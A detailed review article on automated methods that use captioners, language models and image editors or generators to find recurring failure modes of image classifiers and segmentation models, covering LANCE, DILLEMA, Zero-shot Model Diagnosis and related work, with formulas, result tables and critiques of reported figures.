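# Finding the failure modes of vision models automatically with language

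## What these methods look for, and the models they use

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, with a degree of confidence. A detector also marks where each object is in the picture. Vision-language models work with images and text together. Some score how well a sentence fits a picture, and others answer questions about the picture. All of these models make mistakes, some of which recur whenever a picture has a certain property. In the early 2020s, researchers began to build methods that use other AI models to search for these recurring mistakes automatically, with much of the search done in words. The model being examined is the *audited model*, and the models that examine it, often several in a chain, make up the *auditor*.

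*LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) opens with a photograph of huskies pulling a sled, which ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, correctly labels "dog sled". When the researchers used software to replace the huskies with schnauzers and keep the rest of the scene, the classifier no longer gave the right answer, although the correct label was still "dog sled". They guess that this happened because few schnauzers pulled sleds in the training photographs.

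### Why an average hides this

The usual score for a classifier is its accuracy, the share of test pictures that it labels correctly. Suppose that huskies pull the sled in 98 of every 100 test photographs and schnauzers in the other two, and that the classifier is right about 95% of the husky pictures and 20% of the schnauzer pictures. Its accuracy is 0.98 × 95 + 0.02 × 20, or 93.5%. If it were as accurate on schnauzers as on huskies, it would score 95%. Its failures on schnauzers therefore lower the score by only 1.5 points, too little to prompt anyone to look for a cause.

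In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a model that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Its overall area under the ROC curve was 0.87, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 means that every diseased case ranks above every healthy one. It scored 0.94 on collapsed lungs with a chest drain in the picture and 0.77 on those without. A drain is the treatment for a collapsed lung, so the model did worst on patients who had not yet been treated, who are the ones in danger. The overall score hid this because 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had drains. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same problem and cites skin-lesion classifiers that do noticeably worse on darker skin.

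A bigger test set won't reveal that a model has learned the wrong rule if it comes from the same source as the training set. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give a toy example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always in the top right or bottom left of the picture and the moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers broke the link between shape and position. It had learned to use the shape's position and nothing useful about the shape itself. As long as training and test pictures share the pattern, a rule based on position scores the same as one based on shape, so the test can't show which one the network learned.

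### Shortcuts, slices and failure modes

Geirhos and colleagues call a rule of this sort, which does well on standard tests but fails when conditions change, a *shortcut*. One of their examples is a classifier that recognises cows on grass but misses them on a beach. Another is a pneumonia detector that had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and based its predictions on how common pneumonia was there.

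The word also covers the feature that the rule depends on, the grass or the token, which many researchers call a *spurious feature*. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) define a core feature as one that is always part of the object, and a spurious feature as one that tends to appear with the object but isn't part of it, like fingers in pictures of sticking plasters. Somebody has to decide what counts as part of the object, which for a dog sled arguably includes the dogs but not their breed.

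A *slice* is a set of images that share a property, such as collapsed lungs without drains. An *error slice* is one on which the audited model does markedly worse than elsewhere. A *failure mode* is the recurring error that goes with the property. Shortcuts are one cause of error slices. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) surveys published cases and lists two more: the property may be rare in the training data, or the training labels for that slice may often be wrong.

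They also give the definition a formal shape. Let *h* be the audited model, and let *S* equal 1 for images inside the slice and 0 for images outside it. With accuracy as the measure, the slice is an error slice if

$$\mathrm{acc}(h \mid S=1) \;<\; \mathrm{acc}(h \mid S=0) - \varepsilon$$

where ε is a margin that the user picks to suit the application. Eyuboglu and colleagues set it at ten percentage points in their own experiments. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, use a close variant. They take the accuracy on all images of a class, subtract the accuracy on the slice, and ask whether the difference exceeds a threshold, for instance 20 points. Because the class includes the slice, this gap is smaller. If the slice makes up a share *p* of the class, it is (1 − *p*) times the gap between inside and outside. For a rare slice the two versions nearly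 agree, but for a slice that fills half the class, a shortfall of 20 points on one definition is a shortfall of ten on the other.

The inequality alone is too easy to satisfy, because a model's accuracy on any collection of its mistakes is zero. The collection is useful only if its members share something that a person would recognise, a quality that researchers call coherence. A *hypothesis* is a sentence that names the shared property and states that the model fails on images that have it. Johnson and colleagues imagine a company that tests a detector for self-driving cars and gets back groups of photographs. The company can do little with them until someone states that the detector misses stop signs in snow. Then it can collect more snowy photographs or delay the launch in snowy regions. If the hypothesis is false, that effort is wasted, and retraining based on it may even make the detector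 worse on other images.

When researchers know the true slice in advance, they can score a method by *precision at k*, the share of the *k* highest-ranked images in the discovered slice that belong to the true slice. Eyuboglu and colleagues use *k* = 10.

A slice compares different photographs with one another. The schnauzer example compares a photograph with an altered copy of itself, and this is a *counterfactual test*. Take an image *x* with true label *y*. Make a copy *x′*, the *counterfactual image*, in which one named property differs and *y* is still the right label. Run the audited model on both and compare the outputs. Prabhu and colleagues do the comparison in two ways. Over a whole test set, they take the accuracy on the edited images minus the accuracy on the originals. For a single image they take

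$$\Delta p = \left|\,p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x')\,\right|$$

which is the change in the model's confidence in the true label. It can be large even when the final answer stays the same, and because of the absolute value it counts a gain in confidence just like a loss.

If the named property really is the only thing that changed, it must have caused any difference. We can't draw that conclusion from slices of real photographs. Pictures of snowy stop signs, for example, may also tend to be dark, and the darkness could be causing the errors.

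### Searching by hand, and why language helped

Earlier, people found failures by examining a model's errors themselves, which took a lot of expert attention even for one model. A radiologist discovered the chest-drain problem by going through the model's errors and noticing how many of the missed cases had no drain. For *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) formed a panel of five and reviewed all 676 apparent mistakes that one strong classifier made on a portion of ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes. In 298 cases there was no clear mistake, because the model was right or the picture or its label was doubtful. The panel attributed 13.8% of the remaining 378, about 52 pictures, to spurious correlation.

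Singla and Feizi paid online workers to judge a network's internal features rather than its errors. For each of 232 ImageNet classes, they picked the five features that contributed most to the prediction. They showed workers the five pictures that activated each feature most strongly, with the relevant region highlighted, and asked whether that region was part of the object. The workers judged 160 of the 1,160 features spurious. Unlike a review of errors, this approach can catch a shortcut that leads to correct predictions.

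Besides its cost, manual inspection carries a risk of confirmation bias, Eyuboglu and colleagues warn. Experts can list and label the important subgroups beforehand, but then the search covers only the subgroups they listed, as Oakden-Rayner and colleagues point out. Existing records may not fill this gap. In medical imaging, the failures that matter do not always line up with the metadata that developers have, according to *Beyond Metadata* (2026).

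Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also used a simple clustering algorithm to group the collapsed-lung X-rays by the model's internal features. Drains appeared in 17% of images in the high-error cluster and 84% in the low-error cluster, so the algorithm had roughly found the problem. On a set of bone and joint X-rays, the same method found no useful grouping. In both cases, a person still had to work out what the images in each cluster had in common.

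Language eased several of these difficulties. Prabhu and colleagues call it a "concise intermediate scaffold", meaning that a caption keeps the salient contents of a picture and drops most of the rest. Changing "husky" to "schnauzer" in a sentence is much easier than making the same change in an image's pixels. A sentence can also be used to search unlabelled images. Engineers can read, dispute and test the results because they are expressed in words.

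### The models an auditor uses

Many of these methods rely on CLIP, a pair of networks from OpenAI. One network turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers) and the other turns a text into a vector of the same length. The similarity of two vectors *u* and *v* is the cosine of the angle between them,

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two networks together on 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. They worked in batches of 32,768 pairs, and adjusted the networks so that each image landed close to its own text and far from the 32,767 others, and each text likewise. With the trained model, anyone can rank photographs by how well they match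 "a stop sign in snow", or rank candidate sentences by how well they match a photograph.

A *captioner* writes a description of an image. LANCE uses *BLIP-2* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023), which connects an existing image network to an existing language model through a small bridge. Training changes only the bridge. In a typical configuration, the bridge reduces 257 × 1,024 numbers describing the image to 32 × 768, about a tenth as many, and it is trained to keep whatever helps produce the text. Details that people seldom mention in captions are presumably lost first.

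A *language model* is a network trained to continue text, and current ones also follow written instructions. An auditor can use one to propose properties to test, rewrite a caption with one thing changed, or summarise what many captions share. In LANCE, the language model receives only the caption, not the picture, so it suggests changes based on text alone.

A *text-guided editor* turns the rewritten caption back into a picture. Diffusion models have dominated this work since 2022, according to Zang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction-based Image Editing*. Training starts from a real image, usually in compressed form, and mixes in random noise:

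$$z_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,z_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here *z*₀ is the image, ε is the noise, and α falls as the step number *t* grows, until almost nothing of the image remains. A network learns to predict the noise from the noisy image and its caption. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step, using the caption to guide each prediction.

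Editing a picture is harder than generating one, because most of the picture has to stay the same. If a user changes one word of the caption and reruns the process from the same noise, the result is often a completely different picture. Even adding "white" to "dog" can change the dog's shape. Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, address this with the model's attention maps, which record how strongly each word influences each part of the picture. They save the maps from the original run and reuse them in the run with the new caption, which preserves the layout. Reusing them at every step preserves too much, so the model still produces a bicycle when the new caption replaces "bicycle" with "car".

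Newer editors take a photograph and a plain instruction such as "it's now snowing". Batifol, Diagne and colleagues (2025) trained one, *FLUX.1 Kontext*, on millions of image pairs with instructions. It takes three to five seconds per image. Such editors need to be faithful, because a counterfactual test assumes that the edit changes only what was requested. Zang and colleagues had experts rate ten open editors from 2025 on a scale of 1 to 5. The highest average ratings were 3.98 for altering an attribute such as colour or material, 3.85 for changing the background and 3.58 for moving an object.

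### Two routes to a failure

An auditor can combine these parts in two ways. The first is to make new images that test a named property. For example, it can produce pictures in which a dog's breed varies and check whether the audited model's answers change. Some methods edit real photographs, and others generate pictures from a written description. The second is to sort the errors that the audited model has already made on labelled photographs into groups and name what each group has in common. Some of these methods group the images by their CLIP vectors and then describe the groups, while others describe or tag every image first and then look for descriptions that are associated with errors.

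Sorting can only find failures that appear in the dataset. If no test image shows a schnauzer pulling a sled, sorting will not find the schnauzer problem. *FailureAtlas* (2025), which looks for the failures of image generators, adds that a fixed dataset makes it hard to isolate the factor behind an error. Prabhu and colleagues also criticize earlier work of this kind for explaining errors without testing the explanations, and for studying only errors, which misses cases where a shortcut happened to give the right answer.

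Generating images addresses those objections but adds steps that can go wrong. If the captioner, the language model or the image editor makes a mistake, or if the artificial image is a poor substitute for a photograph, an apparent failure of the audited model may be a fault in the audit. An error on a correctly labelled photograph is a real error by the model. Some recent work draws on both approaches. *GH-ESD* (2025), from Apple, uses a language model to help draft hypotheses about where a detector fails, then checks them statistically against the detector's recorded errors.

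## Changing the caption, then editing the image to match

This section describes LANCE, the method behind the schnauzer example, in detail because Prabhu and colleagues published its prompts, filters and settings. It dates from 2023, and nobody would build it from the same models today, but later methods follow the same steps: a captioning model describes the photograph, a language model changes one thing in the description, and an image-editing model changes the photograph to match.

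### Changing one thing in the caption

BLIP-2 writes a caption of at least 20 words. A language model then alters one of five things: the caption's subject, its object, an adjective, the background, or the image domain (photograph, painting, sketch and so on). Given "a hockey puck sitting on top of a wooden table", it might change the table to marble, describe the puck as rustic, turn the picture into a painting, or put the puck in a busy arena.

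To get edits like these, Prabhu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI chat model, write about 600 examples. They then tuned LLaMA-7B, a small model from Meta, on these examples, training only a compact correction to its frozen weights. The tuned model wrote about 35,000 edits of ImageNet captions. The researchers checked 500 by hand and found that 89% changed the right part of the sentence. In most of the others, the model had mistaken another word for the object or the adjective.

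An edit can also change the right answer. If the label is "hockey puck", turning the puck into a basketball makes the test worthless. LANCE therefore drops any edit whose similarity in meaning to the class name exceeds a set threshold. It also drops edits that are close in meaning to the words they replace, since those would test nothing. By the researchers' count, the filter missed 1.6% of the edits it should have stopped. One changed "typewriter" to "painting" in the caption of a photograph labelled "space bar". Neither word is close in meaning to "space bar", but replacing the typewriter with a painting would probably remove the space bar from the image.

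### Editing a real photograph

The editor is Stable Diffusion 1.4 with prompt-to-prompt editing, which needs the attention maps from the run that generated the image. A photograph has no such run, so the program must first construct one, a step called *inversion*.

LANCE uses a version of diffusion whose denoising steps involve no randomness, so a program can approximately reverse them. It starts from the photograph and, at each step, adds the noise that the network predicts instead of subtracting it. After 50 steps it has a noise pattern, and denoising that pattern gives back roughly the same photograph.

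"Roughly" is a problem because of the way the editor uses text. At each step it runs its network twice, once with the caption *c* and once with an empty text ∅, and exaggerates the difference:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon(z,\varnothing) + s\,\big(\epsilon(z,c) - \epsilon(z,\varnothing)\big)$$

LANCE sets *s* to 7.5. This makes the picture follow the caption more closely, but it also magnifies the small errors of the inversion, and the rebuilt picture drifts away from the photograph. *Null-text inversion* corrects the drift. The program first inverts the photograph with little exaggeration and records the state *z* at every step. Then it runs forwards at full strength, and at each step *k* it adjusts the numbers that represent the empty text until the result lands as near as possible to the recorded state:

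$$\min_{\varnothing_k}\ \lVert z_{k-1} - S_{k-1}(\hat z_k, \varnothing_k, c)\rVert^2$$

Here *S* is one denoising step and *ẑ* is the state the forward run has reached. The caption doesn't change, so the program can still swap a word in it.

Now the editor can start again from the same noise with the new caption and copy two kinds of attention maps from the photograph's run. The cross-attention maps link words to regions, so "schnauzer" is assigned the regions that belonged to "husky" and the new dogs appear where the old ones stood. The self-attention maps link regions of the picture to one another and preserve the layout. LANCE copies the cross-attention maps for 80% of the steps. No single percentage works for the self-attention maps, because changing the weather requires more freedom to alter the picture than changing a collar does. The program therefore tries six values between 40% and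 90% and uses a score to choose among them.

### Selecting the usable pictures

That score is CLIP *directional similarity*. Let *x* and *x′* be the original and edited images, *c* and *c′* their captions, and *E*<sub>I</sub> and *E*<sub>T</sub> the CLIP networks for images and text. Then

$$\phi = \frac{\big(E_I(x') - E_I(x)\big)\cdot\big(E_T(c') - E_T(c)\big)}{\lVert E_I(x') - E_I(x)\rVert\;\lVert E_T(c') - E_T(c)\rVert}$$

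This is the cosine between the direction in which the picture changed and the direction in which the caption changed. It is 1 if the two directions are the same, about 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if they are opposite.

Prabhu and colleagues print a different formula, one minus this cosine, which is almost certainly a mistake. Their algorithm keeps an image when φ is *greater* than a threshold of 0.2. Under the printed formula, it would reject a perfect edit, which scores 0, and keep an edit in exactly the wrong direction, which scores 2. The "one minus" probably comes from the work they cite for the measure, *StyleGAN-NADA* (Gal, Patashnik and colleagues, 2021), which used it as a training loss, where lower is better. They credit the 0.2 threshold to *InstructPix2Pix* (Brooks, Holynski and Efros, 2022), where a higher score is better, as with the plain cosine.

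The cosine threshold of 0.2 excludes a good deal, even though it corresponds to an angle of 78 degrees, because two unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions nearly always have a cosine close to 0. The edited picture must also stay similar to the original and match the new caption better than the old one. All of these checks use CLIP, even when CLIP is the model being audited.

### What the edits did to accuracy

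Prabhu and colleagues tested LANCE on Hard ImageNet, a set of 15 ImageNet classes for which classifiers rely heavily on an object's surroundings. LANCE produced 781 edited images from the 750 test photographs, 50 per class. The researchers audited ResNet-50, two more recent classifiers (ViT-B and ConvNeXt) and CLIP. For comparison, they made one set of images by inverting and regenerating the photographs without changing the caption, and another by replacing a random word in the caption with a plausible one from a language model.

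| Accuracy (%) on | ResNet-50 | ViT-B | ConvNeXt | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 79.9 | 85.4 | 85.4 | 56.3 |
| Reconstructed, caption unchanged | 79.9 | 85.4 | 85.2 | 55.9 |
| Random word swaps | 78.8 | 81.9 | 85.8 | 50.1 |
| LANCE edits | 74.0 | 79.0 | 81.2 | 48.3 |

The reconstructed images leave accuracy almost unchanged, so passing a photograph through the editor does no harm in itself. But they can't rule out damage that occurs only when the editor applies old attention maps to new words. The random swaps are a better control for that. They are nearly as far from the originals (51.6) as the LANCE edits are (55.4), by a standard measure of the distance between two sets of images, while the reconstructions are much closer (13.6). Yet random swaps lower ResNet-50's accuracy by only one point, compared with nearly six for LANCE. So for ResNet-50, it matters what the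 caption editor changes. The evidence is much weaker for CLIP, whose accuracy falls six points with random swaps and eight with LANCE.

The exact size of these drops should also be read with caution, because they compare averages over two sets of images with different make-ups. A photograph with several usable edits counts several times in the edited set, and some classes, such as "swimming cap", yielded far more edits than others, such as "hockey puck". Edited swimming caps were also among the hardest images for all the models. The set of originals is uncertain too, because the published percentages fit 576 photographs, not 750. Comparing each edited image with its own original, and then averaging by class, would have avoided this problem.

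The change in confidence, Δ*p*, does compare each image with its own original. Background edits had the largest effect on it, followed by changes of domain. ResNet-50 was the most sensitive of the four models.

Fifteen outside volunteers rated 50 of the edited images, ten for each type of edit. They judged how realistic each image looked, whether it showed the requested change, whether only what the edit required had changed, and whether the original label was still plausible.

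| Type of edit | Realism (1–5) | Shows the change (1–5) | Nothing else changed (1–5) | Label still plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | 4.2 | 3.8 | 4.7 | 97% |
| Object | 4.4 | 3.6 | 4.5 | 94% |
| Adjective | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 99% |
| Domain | 3.9 | 3.7 | 4.7 | 93% |
| Background | 4.2 | 3.3 | 4.4 | 93% |
| All | 4.2 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 95% |

Background edits affected the models most, but they were also the least successful at showing what the caption asked for. Sometimes the editor altered the wrong region. If 5% of the labels are wrong, those errors alone could account for much of a four-to-eight-point drop.

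The editor also made unrequested changes. Changing "woman" to "lifeguard" in the caption made the person muscular and male-looking. Changing "woman" to "middle-aged woman" in a picture labelled "miniskirt" altered the clothes too. Prabhu and colleagues concede that such a picture isn't strictly a counterfactual, because more than one thing differs. They also accept that editing through captions may miss changes that are hard to describe.

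### From single edits to class-level reliances

One failed edit may be an accident, so Prabhu and colleagues looked for patterns across all the edits for a class. They measured how the CLIP vectors of the old and new words differed, sorted the edits into five clusters by that difference, and looked for the clusters with the largest average Δ*p*. Their lab, the Hoffman Lab at Georgia Tech, released this tool with the rest of the code.

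For ResNet-50, the clusters suggested that "howler monkey" predictions depend on background colour and "sunglasses" predictions on the picture being a photograph. "Seat belt" predictions turned out to depend on the type of vehicle, even though the vehicle is barely visible. A separate diagnostic dataset had already linked howler monkeys to background colour, but LANCE's finding that "dog sled" predictions depend on the breed of dog had no such support.

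The researchers followed up two of these results. They changed "photo" to "painting" across all 15 classes, and accuracy fell in every class except "baseball player", so the weakness they had first seen with sunglasses was a general one. They also replaced the huskies with other breeds that commonly pull sleds, and confidence still dropped sharply. This doesn't quite fit their guess that the classifier failed on schnauzers because schnauzers rarely pull sleds. The guess could be right only if those other breeds were also rare in the training photographs, which the researchers didn't check.

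### When the user names the attributes

LANCE gets its ideas for edits from the caption and the language model. In *Zero-shot Model Diagnosis* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2023), the user supplies them. To audit a face classifier, for example, the user types a list of attributes such as "bangs, pale skin, pointy nose", and the system measures how strongly each one affects the classifier. The system needs no test photographs because it generates its own images with StyleGAN, a network that turns a list of "style" numbers *s* into an image, such as a face.

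First the system turns each word into a direction. It subtracts the CLIP vector for "a face" from the CLIP vector for "a face with eyeglasses" and translates the difference into a change in the style numbers, Δ*s*. The edited picture is then

$$\hat x = G\Big(s + \sum_i w_i \frac{\Delta s_i}{\lVert \Delta s_i\rVert}\Big)$$

where *G* is the generator and *w*<sub>i</sub> sets how much of attribute *i* to add or remove. The system adjusts these weights to push the audited model *f* towards the wrong answer. Two penalties hold it back. One preserves the overall structure of the image, and the other keeps CLIP's reading of the true attribute the same, so that the system can't fool an eyeglasses detector by simply removing the glasses. To score a single attribute, it searches along that direction alone and averages the change in the model's output over many images:

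$$h_i = \mathbb{E}\,\lvert f(x) - f(\hat x)\rvert$$

This score resembles LANCE's Δ*p*, but LANCE chooses its edits without using the audited model and then measures their effect. Luo and colleagues search for the most damaging amount of each attribute, so their score is closer to a worst case. Their search follows gradients, so it also needs access to the model's internals, whereas LANCE needs only the model's outputs.

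Unlike LANCE, they tested their system on biases they had planted. They trained an age classifier on 10,000 young people with bangs and 10,000 older people without, with only 100 examples of each of the other two combinations. The system correctly gave bangs the highest score, and it also gave the highest scores to the other biases they planted. On an ordinary classifier for cats and dogs, it picked out green eyes and vertical pupils, which are reasonable features for telling the two apart.

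The result depends heavily on the user's list of attributes, because the system doesn't score any that are left out. With five attributes, it could flip the answer of an age classifier for 62% of faces, and adding beard, smile and lipstick raised this to 91%. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the user needs to know the subject, and that StyleGAN has trouble with pictures unlike those it was trained on. The second limitation rules out most of ImageNet's thousand classes. LANCE's use of captions and a general image editor helps with those classes.

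After the age classifier was trained on the edited faces, the edits left its prediction unchanged 97% of the time, up from 20%. Its accuracy on real faces barely changed, from 86.1% to 86.3%.

### A general language model in place of the tuned one

Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *DILLEMA*, kept BLIP-2 as the captioner but did not use a specially tuned caption editor. They gave the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 the caption, a description of the audited model's task and one worked example. LLaMA-2 first lists the words that could change without affecting the right answer, then suggests alternatives and writes the new caption. It needs the task description because the task determines what can change. If a classifier only has to recognise a car, the street around the car can change, but if a driving system labels every pixel, the road, cars and pedestrians must stay where they are. Rewriting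 the whole sentence also avoids nonsense, such as turning a snowy tundra into a snowy desert.

They used ControlNet to draw a new image from the caption while following the outlines of the original. This is much simpler than inversion and keeps shapes in place. But only the caption's description ties the colours and textures to the original, so other properties are likely to change along with the named one.

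Baresi and colleagues worked at a far larger scale than LANCE. They made 125,000 test images from all 1,000 ImageNet classes in 96 hours on one graphics processor, or about one every three seconds. Error rates rose from 5.3% to 53.3% for the small ResNet-18, from 2.6% to 45.5% for ResNet-50, and from 1.5% to 42.3% for the large ResNet-152. On average, the models made 15 times as many errors.

That ratio is doubtful because the starting figures are far too low for an ordinary test set. These networks normally get between a fifth and a third of ImageNet's test photographs wrong. Baresi and colleagues also report that retraining improved ResNet-18 by 20% on the original tests, which is impossible for a model that already got about 95% of them right.

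The human checks are also inconsistent with each other. Raters agreed that 299 of 300 randomly chosen images kept their label, but they accepted the labels of only 82.7% of the images that ResNet-18 got wrong. If ResNet-18 fails on 53% of all images and 17% of those failures have bad labels, then at least 9% of all images have bad labels. A random sample of 300 should have contained about 28 of them, but raters found only one.

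Baresi and colleagues recognise that a model might fail because a generated picture looks unfamiliar. They answer that people could still recognise the objects, which is weaker evidence than a reconstruction test like LANCE's. They made five versions of each photograph, and the audited model got all five wrong for a third of the photographs. If each version failed independently about half the time, this would happen for only a few percent of photographs. Some photographs may just be hard, but redrawing them could also cause the error, whatever the caption asks for.

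They also tested a model that labels every pixel of simulated street scenes. On edited images, its accuracy fell from 97% to 38% on pavement, but only from 99% to 90% on roads. Its error rate on pedestrians rose by 34 percentage points. The image editor was also worst at preserving pedestrians, keeping them in 11 of the 13 pictures on which raters agreed. Retraining the model with the edited images raised its accuracy on pedestrians in such images from 38% to 62%.

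### Keeping the edit inside the object

Even a small unintended change to an image can spoil a test of a model that labels pixels. In *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) found that text-only editors such as prompt-to-prompt often alter an object's surroundings or edges when they should change only its colour. They call this edit leakage.

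Their method starts like LANCE, with newer parts: LLaVA, a vision-language model, writes the description and Llama 3 rewrites it. To change an object's colour or material, the editor also uses a mask that marks which pixels belong to the object. As it generates the picture, it pushes the attention of the edited word into the mask, and after each step it restores everything outside:

$$z^* \leftarrow M \odot z^* + (1-M)\odot z$$

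*M* is 1 inside the object and 0 elsewhere, *z\** is the edited picture in progress, and *z* is the original at the same step. With this mask, material edits scored 0.004 on one measure of structural change, where lower is better, compared with 0.038 for prompt-to-prompt. To move or shrink an object, the method shifts or rescales its pixels directly. LLaVA then describes what belongs in the gap, and the generator uses that description to fill it.

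They tested 13 models on edited versions of two standard image datasets, Pascal VOC and COCO. The score is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap, divided by the total area they cover together and averaged over classes. The maximum is 100.

| Average of 13 models | Original | Reconstructed | Colour | Material | Weather | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | 84.4 | 83.2 | 80.5 | 60.0 | 79.6 | 76.2 |
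| COCO | 44.6 | 43.9 | 41.9 | 39.2 | 37.5 | 35.6 |

As in LANCE, reconstructing the images lowers scores only slightly. Yin and colleagues conclude that changes of material hurt most, perhaps because the models rely on texture. Material changes do lower scores most on Pascal VOC, by 23 points, but on COCO weather and style changes both lower them more. The editor also tends to turn an object brown when it changes the material to wood, which makes it hard to separate the effect of material from that of color.

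Models that accept any class name as text held up best, keeping 90% to 94% of their score on reconstructed images from Pascal VOC, compared with 81% to 86% for older convolutional networks. This advantage largely disappeared when objects moved or shrank. AugMix, a common training technique that randomly distorts pictures, raised one model's score on reconstructed images from 87.5 to 91.6 but lowered its score on images with changed materials from 61.5 to 56.8.

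To remove faulty pixels, Yin and colleagues run a separate segmentation model and ignore pixels where its error is more than twice, or less than half, the normal error for the class. Some of the ignored pixels may be real failures that several models share. Yin and colleagues chose these limits knowing that useful edits also raise the error, but the filter could still make the audited models look better than they are.

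### Editors that follow instructions

Null-text inversion needs a separate round of fitting for every photograph. Brooks and colleagues avoided this by training an editor to produce the result directly from a picture and an instruction. They built the training set with much the same parts as LANCE. A tuned GPT-3 wrote more than 450,000 editing instructions, each with captions for before and after the edit, and Stable Diffusion with prompt-to-prompt turned the captions into pairs of pictures. The editor worked in seconds, but it had trouble with counting and positions, sometimes changed far more than instructed, and linked professions with gender.

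Image editors from 2025 and 2026 are much better but still have faults. Batifol and colleagues found that when FLUX.1 Kontext makes many edits in a row, the picture degrades, and that slightly rewording the instruction can make a person's face unrecognisable. Editing is also cheap now. *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026) used Qwen-Image-3.0 to alter pictures for training, not auditing, and got 4,396 edits from 5,079 attempts for about 643 yuan, or 0.15 yuan per picture.

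LANCE changes something that shouldn't matter and checks that the model's answer stays the same. Current vision-language models answer questions about a picture, so they can also be tested with edits that should change the answer, which LANCE didn't attempt. *SABRE* (2026) can remove an object or change its colour and then ask about it, so the audited model has to change its answer to stay correct. *SABRE*'s editing prompts state what to preserve as well as what to alter.

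Telling an image editor to preserve the rest of the picture doesn't guarantee that it will, so some auditors now check the result. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) uses FLUX.2 and Gemini Image to make edits such as replacing seagulls with pigeons. A detector and a segmentation model then mark the region that should have changed. The program aligns the two pictures to cancel small shifts, and accepts the edit only if there is enough change inside the region and little outside it. This catches unintended changes that a single CLIP score for the whole picture could miss. It may also reject good edits, because some edits should also affect other parts of the image. When Brooks and colleagues added boats to a lake, their editor added ripples, and when they added a city skyline, it added the reflection.

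## Generating test images from written descriptions

A text-to-image generator needs only a written prompt, whereas an image editor needs an existing photograph to alter. An auditor can therefore ask for an orange minivan in a snowy forest even if the test set doesn't contain one. But the comparison is less controlled than with editing, because no original photograph holds the rest of the scene fixed, so the auditor has to compare failure rates over many pictures.

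### Describing the errors, then generating more like them

In *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022) combine the text-to-image generator Imagen with the captioner Flamingo. They begin with a bare prompt such as "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)" and run the classifier on the generated images. They keep only the images for which none of the classifier's top three guesses is the right label or a close relative of it. They sort these images by the wrong label and group the ones that look alike. Flamingo describes the images in short sentences, and the program joins the sentences that best fit the whole group into a caption. One such caption added that the fly was in focus, on a yellow flower, against a blurred green background.

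Each caption *z* is a hypothesis about the class *y*. To test it, the program gives the caption to Imagen and checks whether the classifier *f* fails more often on the new pictures than on pictures from the bare prompt:

$$P\big(f(x)\neq y \mid z, y\big) \;>\; P\big(f(x)\neq y \mid y\big)$$

The images have to be new because the old ones were all chosen for being misclassified. The program then tries each sentence of the caption separately and drops adjectives to find a short description that still causes failures. For the fly, "it is on a flower" was enough to cause them.

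Wiles and colleagues chose three classes at random and, for each, picked one wrong answer to track. These are the rates for a ResNet-50:

| Class and added sentence | Any bad error | Tracked wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Persian cat, green background | 0.11% → 0.64% | snow leopard: 0.00022% → 0.0032% |
| Fly, on a flower | 0.48% → 4.11% | bee: 0.0014% → 0.72% |
| Crayfish, in a net | 0.93% → 6.31% | chain-link fence: 0.00047% → 1.73% |

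The vision model is 497 times as likely to mistake a fly for a bee when the fly is on a flower. This figure is imprecise because the researchers stopped each count at 20 errors, which took 1.4 million pictures when the prompt didn't mention a flower and 2,800 when it did. The true ratio could plausibly be between about 270 and 920, which is still a very large effect.

It's less clear how well these rates apply to photographs. On ImageNet's own test pictures, the same classifier made bad errors on 16% of Persian cats, 8% of flies and 18% of crayfish, far more than on the generated ones. Wiles and colleagues suggest this is because Imagen draws typical, uncomplicated examples. They also looked for the tracked errors in pictures from Google. The classifier mistook two of 30 flies on flowers for bees, and four of 30 crayfish in nets for chain-link fences. It made neither mistake on ordinary pictures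 of the animals, but differences this small could easily be due to chance.

A larger check tested five ResNet-50s for 36 more confusions that the method had found, using the first 100 Google results for each query. Only six appeared. The clearest was a robin in flight, which the classifiers took for a hummingbird 10.3% of the time, compared with 1.1% for robins in general. Wiles and colleagues think that 100 pictures were too few to reveal the other 30. This is reasonable for confusions that occur once or twice in a hundred pictures, but the classifier had mistaken 42% of generated white, fluffy feather boas for Maltese dogs, and 75% of generated white envelopes with a red dot for ping-pong balls. Errors that common should have shown up unless Google returned the wrong sort of picture.

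The generated failures carry over to other classifiers. The researchers collected 12,332 generated images that one ResNet-50 misclassified, and a second ResNet-50 trained from a different random start also misclassified 78% of them. They also collected failures for a ViT and added some of them to its training data. Its accuracy on the held-out failures rose from 6% to 88%, while its accuracy on ImageNet fell by half a percentage point.

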